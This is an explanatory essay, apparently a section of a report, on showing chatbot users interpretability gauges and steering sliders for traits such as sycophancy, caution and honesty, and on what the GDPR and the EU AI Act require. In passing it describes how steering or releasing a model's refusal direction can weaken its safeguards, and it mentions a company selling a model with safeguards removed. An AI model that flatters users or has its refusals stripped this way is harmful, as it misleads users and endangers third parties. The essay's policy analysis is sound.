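Whoever builds the panel decides which traits it shows, and the builder's interests may differ from the user's. A company whose customers enjoy flattery has a commercial reason to leave out a sycophancy gauge. Its panel could show humour and warmth instead, and every reading might still be accurate. An outside body could require a standard set of readings, but that would help only if somebody had enough access to check them.

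*Our Approach to Safety* explains that Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour from Ember, and that safety researchers could apply for access to them. Removing these features is sensible for a steering tool but would be less sensible for a display, because users might most want to be warned when a feature for malicious behaviour is active. A provider can show how active such a feature is without letting anyone increase it.

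Displaying what the model infers about a user lets the user object to inferences that may affect the answer whether or not anyone sees them. But the display also turns information buried in thousands of numbers into a short statement that other people can read. A teenager who shares a computer with a parent might not want "probably gay" to appear beside a conversation about films, whether or not it is true. An employer that pays for the chatbot might also ask for the inferences. The risk is smaller if the system computes an inference only when the user asks, shows it only to that user and then deletes it. A correction is harder to delete because the system has to remember it for the next conversation.

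Displays of the chatbot's own behaviour expose less about the user, and many people could use them. Karny and colleagues note that millions of people now design chatbots by writing system prompts. But those designers often build for other people. The maker of a companion app could use a sycophancy gauge to find the prompt that makes the chatbot most sycophantic, while the app's users see no gauge. This is a reason to show the gauge to both designers and users.

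Style sliders are the easiest control to defend, because other people don't have much reason to object if someone likes a terse chatbot, and a poor setting is easy to undo. OpenAI tells users that changing ChatGPT's personality does not change the safety rules it follows. A provider that used steering would have a harder time keeping that promise, because steering a model towards a harmless-looking style can also make it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

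Caution is harder to let users adjust, because some of it protects other people. A nurse who already knows a drug's risks has a fair claim to switch off repeated warnings about them. But refusing to help someone poison a relative protects the relative, who never agreed to the setting. Written instructions can at least tell the chatbot to drop the warnings and keep the refusals, whereas changing a single direction for "caution" may affect both.

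People who want a model that rarely refuses can already get one. Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that the startup Abliteration sells a version of the open model GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards. Forbidding a caution slider in ChatGPT would still prevent casual misuse in a product that far more people use, and would avoid giving attackers an easy way to make a more capable model less cautious. But it would not stop a determined person from using a model like Abliteration's.

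There is little reason to offer a slider that lowers honesty. A novelist may need a character who lies, but the chatbot can write that character's lines while remaining honest with the novelist. If someone lowered the slider for a game and forgot about it, a later answer about medication could be false, and the person would have no reason to suspect it. Even raising honesty carries a risk, because the label might be wrong, as "Gender bias awareness" was in Anthropic's tests, and people would probably rely on an honesty label more than on most.

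Access to all of a model's features and activations would give users the most independence from the provider, and auditors could use it to check the provider's own gauges. It would also give attackers the refusal direction and leave everyone else with millions of unreliable labels. Giving this access only to auditors and researchers, and a small tested panel to the public, would keep many of the benefits. Users would then depend on the auditors, so this works only if the auditors are independent and can publish their findings.

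### What EU law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to get a copy of the personal data an organisation processes about them and to have errors corrected. Personal data include opinions as well as facts. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments were the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, if a chatbot company stores a note that a user is probably a woman with a low income, the user can ask to see it and can have it corrected if it is wrong.

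It is less clear whether this right covers an inference that exists only in a model's activations, which the company may discard within seconds and never turn into a statement about anyone. No court appears to have decided the question. Even if the right applied, a printout of 4,096 activation values would hardly be intelligible, as the GDPR requires. A gauge makes the legal position clearer, because a stored reading of "female, 88%" is plainly information about the user. A company that wants to avoid requests for such data therefore has a reason not to build the gauge, or at least not to keep its readings.

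Some gauges would also need a stronger legal basis than others. The GDPR prohibits processing data that reveal someone's ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that this protection also covers data that reveal these things indirectly. The race gauge in TalkTuner's later version would be covered, but the attributes gauged in the original version (age, gender, education and socioeconomic status) are not on the protected list.

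The GDPR comes closest to requiring an explanation of an algorithm when a fully automated decision has a legal or similarly serious effect on someone. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of which personal data the check had used and how, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. But the ruling does not require the explanation to come from a model's activations, and a chatbot's restaurant recommendation is not a decision with legal or similarly serious effects.

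Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Stricter rules will require providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed these stricter rules to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Providers will owe these duties mainly to the employer or bank that uses the system, and a general chatbot does not become high-risk just because someone asks it for career advice.

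Providers of general-purpose models, including the ones behind the major chatbots, must also document the model's architecture and training, among other things, for regulators and for businesses that build on the model. The AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it. Such an evaluation could examine activations, but nothing in the Act entitles users to see the results. Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR specifically requires a company to show users what its model's activations represent or to let users change them.
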